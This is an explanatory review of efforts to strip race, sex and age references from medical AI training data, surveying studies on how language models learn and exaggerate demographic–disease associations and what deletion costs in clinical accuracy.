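# Removing Demographic References from Medical AI Training Data: Bias Reduction and the Loss of Clinical Associations

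## What is removed, and what is removal meant to cure?

Researchers have proposed removing demographic references from training data as one way to reduce prejudice in medical artificial intelligence. A demographic reference is a word or data field that states a patient's race, ethnicity, sex, gender, age or similar group membership. Medical AI systems, especially language models, learn from text full of these references. They learn prejudices from it, such as the claim that certain patients exaggerate their pain, as well as medical facts, such as which diseases are more common in certain groups. Researchers hope that deleting or neutralising the references will remove the prejudice, but the main concern is how much medical knowledge will be lost as well.

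A clinical note might begin "47-year-old Black male with chest pain". Deleting the demographic terms leaves "with chest pain". A more careful program substitutes a neutral noun, "Patient with chest pain", or a placeholder for each missing fact, "[age] [race] [sex] with chest pain". If the note continues "He was shovelling snow when his wife called the ambulance", the program also has to change "he" and "his", and somebody has to decide whether to change "wife".

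Minot, Cheney and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable bias mitigation for textual data*, used statistics to choose which words to remove. They ranked words by how much their use differed between the notes of male and female hospital patients. Pronouns ranked highest, but "husband", "wife" and "daughter" also ranked high, as did the clinical findings "hysterectomy" and "scrotal". Removing enough words to hide a patient's sex will therefore also remove some of the patient's history.

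### Four places where removal can happen

Language models are trained on text in stages, and removing demographic references has different effects at each stage. Developers first pretrain the model on an enormous corpus, much of it web pages and encyclopaedia articles, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts missing or upcoming words well. This training gives the model its grammar, facts and associations. If "male" and "heart attack" often occur together in the corpus, "male" will raise the probability that the model gives to "heart attack", whether or not the link is medically sound.

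Many medical models then go through a second, much smaller round of training on clinical text. ClinicalBERT, for example, starts from the general model BERT and is trained further on notes from MIMIC-III, a database of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. Minot and colleagues explain that this extra round improves performance on clinical tasks because hospital notes have their own vocabulary and style.

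Deleting references from the pretraining corpus is the most thorough option, since an association that never enters the model needs no later correction. It is also the most expensive, because it requires training from scratch, and only the developer can do it. A deletion program removes references from epidemiology textbooks as well as internet forums. The model can still learn associations through other words, such as names or neighbourhoods.

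The clinical text is small enough for a hospital or a university group to edit, but editing it changes only what the model learns from the notes, not what it learned earlier from the general corpus. It is unclear how much of a clinical model's prejudice comes from the notes. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) took 98 sentences from MIMIC-III, varied the patient description in each across eight combinations of race and gender, and measured how the model's probabilities for words like "refused", "agreed" and "agitated" changed. Of 32 statistically significant shifts, 21 ran in the opposite direction to the word's frequency in the notes. "Refused" appears about twice as often in notes on Black patients as in notes on white patients (15.38 against 7.75 times per 10,000 words), yet the model gave it a lower probability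 for a Black woman than for a white man.

The evidence does not fully support Soetan's conclusion that the bias arises mostly inside the model. ClinicalBERT was trained on general text before it was trained on clinical notes, and the audit does not separate associations learned from that text from any the model added. The word counts also cover all notes on a group's patients, including notes that never name the group, so they only roughly indicate what deletion would change. Whether the associations came from general text or from the model itself, editing the notes alone would probably leave many of them in place.

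Masking, the third option, uses software to strip the references from a case before the trained model receives it. It is cheap, it works on a commercial model whose internals the hospital cannot access, and a clinician can switch it off for one patient. However, the associations stay in the model, and cues other than the removed references can still trigger them. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) cites work in which dialect brought out covert prejudice in language models' decisions, and patients who type in their own symptoms may write in dialect.

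Masking also doesn't help when the model itself supplies the demographics, because the request contains none to mask. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* cites an experiment in which researchers asked GPT-4 to describe a case of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs. The model wrote about a Black patient 97% of the time and a Black woman 81% of the time.

The last place to remove demographic information is the model's internal representations. A model turns each word or passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. Researchers can find the direction that separates "she" from "he" in these vectors and subtract it from words that ought to be neutral. Or they can train the model against a second network that predicts the patient's sex from the vectors, and penalise the model whenever the prediction is correct. Both methods require access to the model's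 internals. In principle they can remove group information that no word list contains, because they work on what the model has computed from the text. But the direction that separates men from women encodes the link between men and prostate disease as well as prejudice, so somebody still has to decide which words may keep their link to sex.

### Three faults that share the name "bias"

*Bias in medical AI* (Cross, Choma and Onofrey, 2024) defines bias as anything that leads an algorithm to produce "differential or inequitable outputs and outcomes". This broad definition covers three separate faults, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

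One problem removal is meant to cure is unequal error, where the model is wrong more often, or in a more harmful direction, for one group than for another. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care. At the score where enrolment became automatic, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients, 4.8 conditions against 3.8. The program used predicted medical costs for the next year as a stand-in for need, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But Black patients cost roughly $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of illnesses, because they received less care. This is label bias, an error in the recorded outcome that differs between groups. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that closing the gap in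 health at that threshold would raise the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The program never received the patient's race, so changing "Black" to "white" in a record would not have changed the score. It was therefore free of the second fault, a recommendation that changes when only the group changes. Researchers look for that fault with a counterfactual test, in which they give a model the same case several times with a different demographic reference and compare the answers. *Assessing Biases in Medical Decisions via Clinician and AI Chatbot Responses* did this in May 2023 with 19 written cases in which the right care did not depend on race, gender or income. In one case, a chatbot suggested coronary artery disease for Black men, white men and white women, but not for Hispanic men, Black women or Hispanic women. Some of that pattern may be noise, because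 a chatbot's answers vary from run to run and the researchers kept only the first response to each version.

An answer that changes with the patient's sex can also be correct. Doctors diagnose anaemia at a lower haemoglobin level in women than in men. A model that follows this rule can give a man and a woman different answers for the same blood count, while a model with a single cut-off would either call too many healthy women anaemic or miss anaemic men. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) make the general point in legal terms. A designer can deliberately and formally treat groups differently (treatment disparity) to get rid of differences in their outcomes (impact disparity).

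Some associations are stereotypes, meaning that the model overstates or makes up a link between a group and a trait or disease. In *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms*, Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent 1,000 heart attack patients, and 927 of them were men, compared with a real share of about 61%. They also took 50 real heart and vascular notes, swapped the patient's gender, and asked GPT-4o for diagnoses 100 times per version. Accuracy differed significantly in 11 of the 50 notes, to women's disadvantage in eight and to their advantage in three. Krieger and colleagues stress the harm in those eight, with reason, since in some of them the model also ranked anxiety or panic higher for women. But in the other 39 notes, a very strong stereotype had no detectable effect on diagnostic accuracy.

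Stereotyped associations are the easiest of the three to measure, but they may not be a reliable proxy for the other two. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) compared bias inside word representations with bias in the applications built on them, across hundreds of trained models, and found no reliable correlation. Those models were of an older type, and *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) describes the later evidence as mixed, with some studies of prompted models reporting a stronger link.

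*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out that even measurements of association give conflicting results. ClinicalBERT may be an example. The review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* reports that one team found little bias inside the model but unequal results on real patient data, whereas Soetan found a lot of bias inside it. More than one model has that name, which may explain part of the difference. A developer who sees a stereotype score fall after deleting demographic words has learned little about the model's errors or recommendations.

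### Fairness through unawareness

The argument for removal, which predates language models, is that a system cannot discriminate on information it does not receive. Machine-learning researchers call this fairness through unawareness. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines it formally. Let A be the protected attribute, X everything else on record about the person, and Ŷ the prediction. Any rule that computes Ŷ from X alone meets the definition, however it uses X. A model that follows such a rule is a blind model, and one that also receives A is an aware model.

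Computer scientists criticized the removal of sensitive attributes before the practice had a name. In *Discrimination-aware data mining*, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008) called removing all discriminatory attributes naive and showed that it fails when other background knowledge is available. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) wrote of "fairness through blindness" and included in their "catalog of evils" the way it can be circumvented, since a person's other data often encode the deleted attribute.

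Kusner and colleagues credit the idea to *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning*, a 2016 paper by Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues that was more favorable to it. The paper argues that a decision process can be unfair because of the information it uses, regardless of the results. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked 100 American online workers which facts a program may fairly use to predict whether an offender will reoffend. Only 21% accepted race, rising to 42% if it made the prediction more accurate. For gender, the figures were 26% and 55%. The sample is small and the subject is crime, but the results suggest that many people object to using race even when it improves accuracy. The law also discourages such use. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) links unawareness to avoiding "disparate treatment", the American legal term for decisions explicitly based on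 a protected attribute.

Withholding race from a model can also create unfairness. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that predicts accidents from the colour of a car. Aggressive drivers like red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also like red cars but drive no worse than anyone else. In a simple linear version, U is aggressiveness, A is 1 for members of that race and 0 for others, the preference for red is X = aA + bU, and the accident risk is Y = cU, with a, b and c all positive. A model that is given race can subtract its effect on X and recover the true risk, since (c/b)(X − aA) = cU. A model that is given only X must predict kX for some positive k, which equals kaA + kbU, so members of the group pay ka more than other people who drive the same way.

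The counterfactual test would not detect this. It changes one word and holds the rest of the record fixed, so a blind model passes automatically. Counterfactual fairness, the standard that Kusner and colleagues propose, is harder to meet. It requires the prediction to stay the same if the person had belonged to another group and everything that membership causes, including car colour, had changed as well.

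All of this assumes that the data is a table with a demographic column to drop. Minot and colleagues remark that unawareness "does not neatly translate" to free text. In the shovelling patient's note, for example, the mention of a wife can suggest the patient's sex even if the note never states it.

### Race, ancestry and sex

The argument for removal also depends on which word is removed from the note. *Why fairness in clinical language models is an alignment problem*, a post by researchers who built such models, calls race a social designation that marks differences in exposure to hardship and institutional harm. If so, deleting "Black" from the chest pain note loses little direct biological information, though it may also hide evidence of that harm. Cross and colleagues likewise deny that race is a biological construct, and suggest that measures of deprivation can often represent the relevant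 differences better.

Ancestry, meaning genetic descent, is relevant to inherited disease and some drug responses, but race categories match it only roughly. Someone who wants to remove "Black" from a note because it is a poor guide to a patient's genes may still want to keep a specific statement about descent or, preferably, a genetic test result.

Sex affects disease directly, through anatomy and hormones. Minot and colleagues found that 61% of MIMIC-III patients with a urinary tract infection were women, although most patients in the database were men. Gender, the social counterpart of sex, affects who seeks care and whom doctors believe, but medical notes seldom distinguish between the two. A deletion list that treats "Black", "male" and "47-year-old" alike therefore removes three different kinds of information.

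Two aims compete here: treating patients equally, so that the same complaint gets the same answer whoever has it, and fitting care to the patient, by using whatever helps to diagnose that person correctly. These aims can conflict within a single document. *GPT-4 improves sex-specificity in cardiovascular patient education but may perpetuate gender biases* reports that when GPT-4 rewrote heart disease leaflets for men and for women, it mostly added clinically relevant facts about each sex. It also added clichés about "bottling up emotions", and it left erectile dysfunction, a warning sign of heart disease, out of four of the seven leaflets for men.

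Dwork and colleagues propose treating similar individuals similarly, a principle both camps could accept. Formally, the difference in how two people x and y are treated may never exceed d(x, y), a measure of how different they are for the task at hand. What counts as fair therefore depends on how d is defined. Someone must decide whether a man and a woman of 47 with the same chest pain are similar patients, and Dwork and colleagues expect that decision to come from outside the model, for example from a regulator or a civil rights organisation.

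## What do models learn about groups and diseases from text?

A language model learns about groups and diseases from which words writers put near each other, not from a table of disease rates. If many case reports in the pretraining text describe a Black woman with sarcoidosis, the model becomes more likely to predict "sarcoidosis" after "Black woman", and "Black woman" in a passage about sarcoidosis.

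How often a text mentions a group and a disease together is a poor substitute for prevalence, the share of a group that has a disease. Writers often mention a patient's race only when the patient is not white. Some mentions also don't describe who has the disease. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (Hansen, Andersen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "He discovered ovarian cancer", which a program that counts neighbouring words would record as a link between men and ovarian cancer.

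Even perfectly representative text would leave room for a mistake, because it contains two different probabilities. Descriptions of patients with disease D mostly teach P(G | D), the share of those patients who belong to group G. A doctor usually wants P(D | G), the chance that a member of the group has the disease. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(G | D) = P(D | G) × P(G) / P(D)

If a group makes up 12% of the population and has three times everyone else's risk of a disease, its share of the patients is 0.12 × 3 / (0.12 × 3 + 0.88 × 1), or about 29%. Despite the group's higher risk, about seven in ten patients come from outside it.

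### Word counts against real disease rates

In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) compared word counts, model outputs and real disease rates. They listed terms for 89 diseases, six racial or ethnic groups and three gender categories, then searched for them in The Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of English text used for pretraining. They counted one co-occurrence each time a disease term and a group term appeared within a window of 50 to 250 tokens (words or pieces of words). White was the most mentioned racial or ethnic group for 87 of the 89 diseases.

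To find out what models had learned, Chen and colleagues filled ten sentence templates with every pairing of disease and group. One template was "[Disease] patients are usually [Demographic Group] in America". They averaged each model's raw scores over the templates and ranked the groups for each disease. Pythia and Mamba had been trained only on The Pile, so the researchers could compare their rankings with the counts from that text. They also tested public models of the time, such as Llama 3 and Mistral.

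Real disease rates were harder to find. For more than two thirds of the diseases, published studies reported prevalence too inconsistently to compare. Only 15 diseases had usable official US figures, which came from a national household survey.

Chen and colleagues compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, a statistic based on whether two rankings put each pair of groups in the same order. If C pairs are in the same order and D are in opposite orders, tau is (C − D) / (C + D). Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and unrelated rankings score about 0. Five groups make ten pairs, so a model that orders seven pairs correctly and three wrongly scores 0.4.

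The models' rankings followed the counts in the training text, regardless of model size or design, and had almost no correlation with real prevalence. No tested model exceeded a tau of 0.35, which corresponds to ordering about two in three pairs correctly, compared with one in two by chance.

This is strong evidence that the models hadn't learned a reliable table of rates, but several features of the test probably make them look worse than they were. The quoted template is about which group most patients belong to, P(G | D), while the official figures are rates within each group, P(D | G). A model that completed the template correctly would often rank white Americans first because there are so many of them, and would score lower as a result. The raw scores also depend on how common a group's name is in English. When two groups have nearly the same rate, reversing their order is a trivial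 error, but tau penalizes it as much as reversing two groups with very different rates.

The counts are flawed because "white" also matches "white blood cells". This phrase is so common in medical text that it may account for a good part of white people's lead in the counts. Chen and colleagues tried software that distinguishes the senses of a word, but dropped it because it was too slow for a corpus of this size. A deletion program with the same word list would damage sentences about white blood cells.

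Hansen and colleagues did a similar count, and a different group came first, although several researchers worked on both projects. They searched RedPajama, a public imitation of the data behind Meta's first LLaMA model, for 18 diseases. Within a 100-word window, 45.7% of the racial terms referred to Black people and 37.7% to white people, who made up about 12% and 58% of the American population. Hispanic people made up almost 19% of the population but 7.9% of the mentions. Like the earlier count, this one can mistake "black" the colour for a reference to race. Hansen and colleagues also suggest that white is the unstated default in much writing. Which group comes first seems to depend heavily on the corpus, the diseases and the word lists, and neither count is a good guide to who is ill.

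They also found that only 8.2% of disease mentions had a racial term nearby, while 43.3% had a gendered one. Deleting gendered terms would therefore affect much more of what a model reads about disease than deleting racial terms would.

### What happens when models invent patients

Rankings can't show how strong an association is. Zack, Lehman and colleagues measured strength in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4* (2024) by repeatedly asking GPT-4 to invent patients with a given disease. The sarcoidosis figures in the previous section come from this work. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues report from that study, in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025), that GPT-4 made 97% of the rheumatoid arthritis patients female, compared with about 66% in reality.

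Newer models have not clearly improved on GPT-4. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which both write out their reasoning before answering. Each model wrote 1,000 cases for each of 18 conditions, 36,000 in all, and the prompts specified an American population. They called a condition misrepresented if a group's share of the cases differed from published estimates by more than 20 percentage points.

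| Model | Conditions misrepresented by race | Conditions misrepresented by gender | Median excess of Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (Zack and colleagues) | 12 of 18 | 12 of 18 | 15 points |
| o3-mini | 14 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 44 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 of 18 | 12 of 18 | 31 points |

The GPT-4 row comes from the older publication, so different prompts may explain some of the gap. But the newer prompts named the country, which should have helped.

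Part of this can happen even when a model has learned the correct ratio. If two thirds of people with rheumatoid arthritis are women, "a woman" is the best single guess about the next patient, so a model that makes the best guess 1,000 times will produce 1,000 women. Docking and colleagues raise the possibility that the models write typical cases instead of a representative sample, and they found that both models consistently exaggerated whichever gender was already in the majority.

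The same explanation doesn't fit race well. Black Americans are a minority of the people with high blood pressure, so a model that always chose the most common patient would choose a white one. Instead, the models overrepresented Black patients in high blood pressure, lupus (an autoimmune disease), pre-eclampsia (a dangerous condition of pregnancy) and sarcoidosis. The models seem to treat the group with the highest risk as the group with the most patients, which is the confusion between P(D | G) and P(G | D). Docking and colleagues read 20 of DeepSeek-R1's chains of reasoning and found that it used phrases like "more prevalent in", without any figures, when choosing patients. These phrases are consistent with that confusion, though 20 is a small sample.

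Models also exaggerate demographic patterns in psychiatric cases. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) reports that models almost always made psychiatric patients female, across prompts and repeated runs. In reality, depression and anxiety disorders are only about 1.5 to 2 times as common in women as in men. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026), four inexpensive models, including Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V3, completed 28,800 simulated psychiatric assessments, and the resulting patients did not resemble any real population.

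In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) tested more capable models with prompts that contained little besides the patient's demographics. Vohra asked for a diagnosis from an attached medical image but attached no image, and ran the request 100 times for each of 12 combinations of age, sex and race. For a supposed chest X-ray, GPT-5.4 diagnosed sarcoidosis in 77 of 100 runs for a 32-year-old Black man and in 77 for a Black woman of the same age. For a 32-year-old white man, its most frequent answer was a collapsed lung. Claude Opus 4.7 refused most requests, but it diagnosed sarcoidosis in 43 runs for the young Black man and 13 for the young Black woman. One of its answers about the woman included "suspected, based on demographics and classic pattern". Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always refused.

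These results are sensitive to wording. When the patient was a 65-year-old white man with a "skin mole", Claude diagnosed melanoma, a skin cancer, in 94 of 100 runs. When Vohra changed "mole" to "lesion", Claude refused in all 100 runs. GPT-5.4, tested on an older woman described as "brown", kept its usual diagnosis after the same change.

Vohra notes that melanoma is more common in older white men and sarcoidosis in Black Americans, and argues that the experiment cannot distinguish learned prejudice from accurate knowledge of prevalence. Accurate knowledge could explain why sarcoidosis becomes more likely for a Black patient, but it could hardly explain 77 diagnoses in 100, since sarcoidosis is rare in every group and most young people who have a chest X-ray do not have it.

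### Where a model keeps the association

Ahsan and colleagues looked for these links inside OLMo-7B-Instruct, a small model whose internals are public. Like GPT-4, the model exaggerates them. Women made up 94% of the multiple sclerosis patients it invented, compared with about 76% in American studies, and 98% of the sarcoidosis patients, compared with 64%.

Ahsan and colleagues used activation patching, which copies numbers that a model computed for one text into its processing of another. They took the numbers that OLMo computed for "Male" in the sentence "The patient is Male". They then inserted these numbers at the end of the disease's name, in one middle layer of the network, while the model was processing a request for a multiple sclerosis case. At normal strength, the insertion had little effect. At double strength or more, it made every patient male and changed little else in the case.

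The numbers for "prostate", taken from a request about prostate cancer, had the same effect, though that request didn't mention a man. They also worked outside medicine. In sentences about nurses and secretaries that OLMo had completed with "she", the prostate numbers changed the pronoun to "he" in 25 of 26 cases. So in this model, the name of a disease can imply a sex even after masking has removed every demographic word from the prompt. Information about race was more spread out. Ahsan and colleagues had to alter several layers together to change it, and only partly succeeded.

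### False claims, and what the training text contributes

Some of what models learn is false. In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude nine questions, five times each. Several questions came from a survey of false beliefs among medical trainees. All four models gave wrong answers about skin thickness, which does not differ between Black and white people, but correctly denied that white people have larger brains. GPT-4 rejected the supposed racial difference in pain every time, while Claude sometimes offered a biological explanation for it.

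Omiye and colleagues found that the models gave race-based lung values only when the question mentioned a Black patient. But ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 included race in the formula for kidney function even when the question did not mention it. Masking would have prevented the lung error but not the kidney error.

These results come from 45 answers by each of four mid-2023 models, which their developers have since replaced. But the source of the errors remains. In *How does my language model understand clinical text?*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) found that a non-negligible portion of the documents in pretraining corpora support disputed medical claims, which models can then repeat. Race-based kidney formulas were standard in medicine for years, so many reputable texts recommend them.

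In *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025) tested whether a better corpus would fix this problem. They built HC4, a corpus of 89 billion tokens from journals, clinical guidelines and other medical sources. They then trained three types of model separately on HC4 and on equal amounts of text from two general web corpora, SlimPajama and FineWeb, producing nine models. Because each type of model was trained on all three corpora, differences between its three versions can be attributed to the text.

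The test used examination cases about patients in pain. For each case, Maslenkova and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gave to various drugs with and without the patient's ethnicity, sex or age in the prompt. They counted the drugs whose probability rose significantly for a group and subtracted those whose probability fell. The test did not define a right prescription, so a positive score means only that naming the group made prescriptions more likely.

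All nine models responded to demographic words, but in different directions. The models trained on HC4 tended to prescribe more pain relief to Black and Asian patients, while the web-trained models tended to prescribe them fewer opioids. For elderly patients, the HC4 models prescribed fewer opioids and the web-trained models tended to prescribe more pain relief. The type of network also mattered, as a Llama model trained on FineWeb prescribed more opioids for every ethnicity except Asian, unlike the other two FineWeb models.

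Web-trained models also tended to reduce opioids for patients described as white, so any mention of ethnicity may cause some of the effect. The models had only 124 to 179 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and Maslenkova and colleagues expect some of the sensitivity to fade in larger ones. Still, the experiment shows that training on carefully selected medical text can change a bias without removing it.

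If the same text can produce different biases in different models, the models themselves must contribute to the bias. Hansen and colleagues found signs of this when they compared RedPajama with Zack's GPT-4 cases. RedPajama slightly overrepresented Asian people in passages about hepatitis B, and GPT-4 overrepresented them far more. For tuberculosis, RedPajama underrepresented Hispanic people, but GPT-4 overrepresented them. Hansen and colleagues suggest that a model may connect race to illness through a third idea, such as poverty, which their counts would miss. However, OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, so the comparison relies on RedPajama as a substitute.

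Soetan, who audited ClinicalBERT, makes the strongest claim that models go beyond their data. Soetan uses "amplification" to mean that a model gives a word a higher probability for the group whose hospital notes use it less often. Most people would take the term to mean exaggerating a difference already in the notes. Of the 15 significant results for Black patients, 12 ran opposite to the word frequencies in the notes. For example, ClinicalBERT made "agitated" less probable for Black patients, although the word was about equally frequent in notes on Black and white patients (4.62 and 4.38 times per 10,000 words).

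The numbers behind the claim are unreliable. Soetan reports 32 significant results in one place and 17 in another, and lists only the 17. "Compliance" is more frequent in notes on white patients than on Black patients in one passage, but less frequent in a table. This matters because the method depends entirely on which frequency is higher. The rates for Asian patients are all multiples of 4.76 per 10,000, as a sample of only about 2,100 words would produce. If the sample was that small, one more "agitated" would raise the Asian rate for that word from zero to above the white rate, and the model's higher probability for Asian men would agree with the notes instead of contradicting them. The audit shows that ClinicalBERT responds to demographic words, but it is weak evidence about where that response came from.

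### What deletion would lose

If most of the associations a model learns between groups and diseases are wrong, deleting the references behind them loses less useful knowledge than critics fear. The evidence suggests this is the case for race. The Cross-Care rankings were barely better than chance, and newer models still greatly overrepresent Black patients in the cases they generate, so such models are a poor source of knowledge about racial differences in disease. Some evidence also suggests that accuracy doesn't depend on these associations. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* cites a study in which GPT-4 diagnosed patients of different races and ethnicities about equally well.

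Deletion is harder to judge for sex, because models usually get the direction of a difference between the sexes right but its size wrong, as with rheumatoid arthritis. Deletion would remove both the accurate and the inaccurate information. The evidence also covers only 15 common conditions from a household survey, so it does not settle how well models reflect the diseases that textbooks most firmly link to a group.

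Hansen and colleagues oppose removing all demographic references because links between diseases and groups can make care more personal and effective. They did not train a model without the references, so they could not say how much of that benefit today's models deliver. But removing the references does not teach a model more accurate rates. If a model wrongly expects nearly every lupus patient to be a woman, removal would at best leave it with no expectation about the patient's sex, when it should expect a woman most of the time.

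Stripping racial terms from the corpus would also remove them from text that refutes medical myths. GPT-4 could reject the myth about pain partly because people have written that Black and white patients do not differ in this way, and that believing otherwise has harmed Black patients. Omiye and colleagues think that later training on human ratings may have helped too.

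## What happens when demographic words are taken out of training text?

Developers can edit demographic references in four main ways, and each leaves the model with different text to learn from. The table shows what each one does to the sentence "She is a Black woman with lupus."

| Method | What the model reads | What it learns about sex and lupus |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion from a word list | "is a with lupus" | Nothing |
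| Neutral replacement | "They are a patient with lupus" | Nothing |
| Swapping | The original, plus "He is a white man with lupus" | Men and women have it equally often |
| Dropping the document | Nothing | Nothing, and nothing else about lupus either |

Deleting demographic words leaves broken sentences. Replacing them with neutral words keeps the grammar intact, but the program has to work out whom each pronoun refers to, because "she" might be the patient, her daughter or her surgeon. Removing whole documents suits hateful pages, though it also removes whatever else those pages contained from the training data.

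Many experiments on pretraining text swap demographic words instead of removing them, so the text still refers to groups. A common version, counterfactual data augmentation, keeps each sentence and adds a copy with the group reversed. If a corpus has w sentences that link a disease to women and m that link it to men, the edited corpus has w + m of each. The model then learns a ratio of one to one, whatever the real ratio is. This is the intended result for sentences about engineers and nurses, but in medical text the model would learn that half of all prostate cancer patients are women.

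### Deleting 20 words, then 268

Minot and colleagues tested deletion on real hospital notes. They first chose 20 words by hand, mostly obvious ones such as pronouns, and deleted them from about 1,300 documents in a public collection called n2c2. They then trained BERT to guess each patient's sex from the remaining text. How well BERT guesses shows how much information about sex the text still contains.

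They scored the guesses with the Matthews correlation, which uses all four outcomes of a yes-or-no test: true positives (TP), true negatives (TN), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN).

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation is 1 for a perfect classifier, about 0 for guessing, and −1 for a classifier that is always wrong. It is stricter than accuracy when one answer is much more common. If one patient in ten has a disease, a classifier that predicts "no disease" for every patient is 90% accurate, but its Matthews correlation is 0 by convention.

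With all the words in place, BERT scored 0.94. After the deletion and one epoch of training (one pass through the notes), it scored −0.06, no better than chance. After ten epochs it was back to 0.88. ClinicalBERT fell from 0.92 to 0.00 after one epoch and recovered to 0.56 after ten.

The one-epoch result therefore reflects how quickly BERT learned, not how much information was left. With the obvious words gone, the model needed more passes to find the subtler clues. A developer who stopped after the first pass would have wrongly concluded that the notes no longer revealed the patient's sex. Researchers have also inferred patients' race from redacted notes.

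Minot and colleagues then replaced the handmade list with one drawn from the data, using the much larger MIMIC-III database. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Rank all words by frequency, once in the notes on women and once in the notes on men. The most common word in each set has rank 1.
2. Give each word a score for how much its two ranks, r₁ and r₂, differ: ((α + 1)/α) × |1/r₁^α − 1/r₂^α|^(1/(α + 1)), with α set to 1/3.
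3. Sort the words by score and go down the list until the scores add up to a chosen share of the total, such as 10%.
4. Replace all the words above that point with spaces, in the training notes and the test notes alike.

The formula gives more weight to common words. A word whose ranks in the two sets differ a hundredfold scores about 1.9 if those ranks are 10th and 1,000th, but about 0.3 if they are 10,000th and 1,000,000th. The algorithm therefore deletes pronouns long before it reaches rare anatomical terms.

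Deleting only 268 words removed the first 10% of the difference between the two sets of notes and lowered the score for guessing sex from above 0.9 to about 0.2. Further deletion had much less effect. The score reached zero only when nearly 80% of the difference was gone, and by then many notes had lost most of their text.

A list drawn from data differs from one a person would write. "Grandmother" ranks 3,571st, because its appearance in a note is weak evidence of whether the patient is a man or a woman. But "Flomax", a drug often prescribed for prostate trouble, ranks 11th, and "hypothyroidism", an underactive thyroid, ranks 12th. So even the lightest trim deletes a drug and a diagnosis along with the pronouns. A model trained on the trimmed text can no longer identify hypothyroidism from a note unless the note also describes it in other words.

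### Why one diagnosis failed

To measure how much clinical information trimming removed, Minot and colleagues trained ClinicalBERT to recognise the ten most common diagnoses in MIMIC-III. The 268-word trim had almost no effect on the scores for most of them. Scores for six of the ten stayed close to their original level until trimming had removed about 80% of the difference between male and female patients' notes. At the heaviest trim tested, the scores for most diagnoses had fallen by between 5% and 40% of their original value. A 40% loss is large, but a developer could stop well before that point and still hide most of the information about sex.

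Urinary tract infection was the exception, as the model could no longer recognise it at all. It was the only one of the ten diagnoses with more female than male patients. The model had already been bad at recognising it from the full notes, scoring 0.23, compared with 0.67 for coronary atherosclerosis (narrowed heart arteries).

By a rough calculation, sex alone could account for most of the model's original score of 0.23 on the infection. Women made up 61% of the patients with the infection and about 44% of all patients in the database. If the model had to separate infected patients from an equal number of typical ones, a rule that predicted infection for every woman and no man would score about 0.17. A model that had relied on sex would therefore have little of its score left after the trim. Coronary atherosclerosis also had a skewed sex ratio, with 65% men, but the notes on those patients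 presumably contained plenty of other evidence.

It is debatable whether this counts as a loss of medical knowledge. Women get more urinary infections than men for anatomical reasons, so the association is real. But a model that mostly flagged women was not diagnosing the infection very well even before the demographic words were removed.

Minot and colleagues also ran a simpler classifier on 123 diagnoses after trimming half of the total difference. Its performance fell little for most diagnoses, and the size of the loss was almost unrelated to the share of women among the patients. This makes it less likely that the results for the ten common diagnoses reflect a favorable selection.

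Still, the task was easy to do without demographic information. Hospital notes often name the diagnosis, and a model that reads "atrial fibrillation" can record it without knowing the patient's sex. Sex matters more when a doctor has only symptoms and test results to go on, and the experiment did not cover that situation.

### Changing only the doctors' pronouns

One way to protect medical information is to edit only the references that have no medical use. Schaefer and Roberts (2025), in *Gender-Neutral Large Language Models for Medical Applications*, did this with 379,000 research abstracts from 1965 to 1980, when authors routinely called a surgeon "he". They used a large language model, Llama 3.1, to identify whom each pronoun referred to and whether that person was a patient, an author, a named individual or somebody described by occupation. The model identified the right person about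 99% of the time when checked against human labels. They then changed "he" or "she" to "they" only for people described by occupation. They left patients' pronouns alone because diseases such as prostate and ovarian cancer depend on sex.

The program changed 1,400 abstracts, fewer than four in a thousand. Schaefer and Roberts trained one copy of BERT, which they called MOBERT, on the edited collection and another on the original. They then gave both models 50 later sentences with a pronoun missing. MOBERT filled the gap with "they", "them" or "their" in 70% of the sentences, compared with 4% for the model trained on the original abstracts. BERT without this extra training did so in 40%.

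A small edit can thus have a large effect on one specific behaviour, but the effect depended on how often each occupation appeared in the edited abstracts. MOBERT used neutral pronouns in all ten sentences about physicians and all ten about surgeons, but in only three of ten about nurses, the rarest of the five occupations. Nursing was also the only occupation in the test stereotyped as female, so the edit may have worked least well where the stereotype favours "she".

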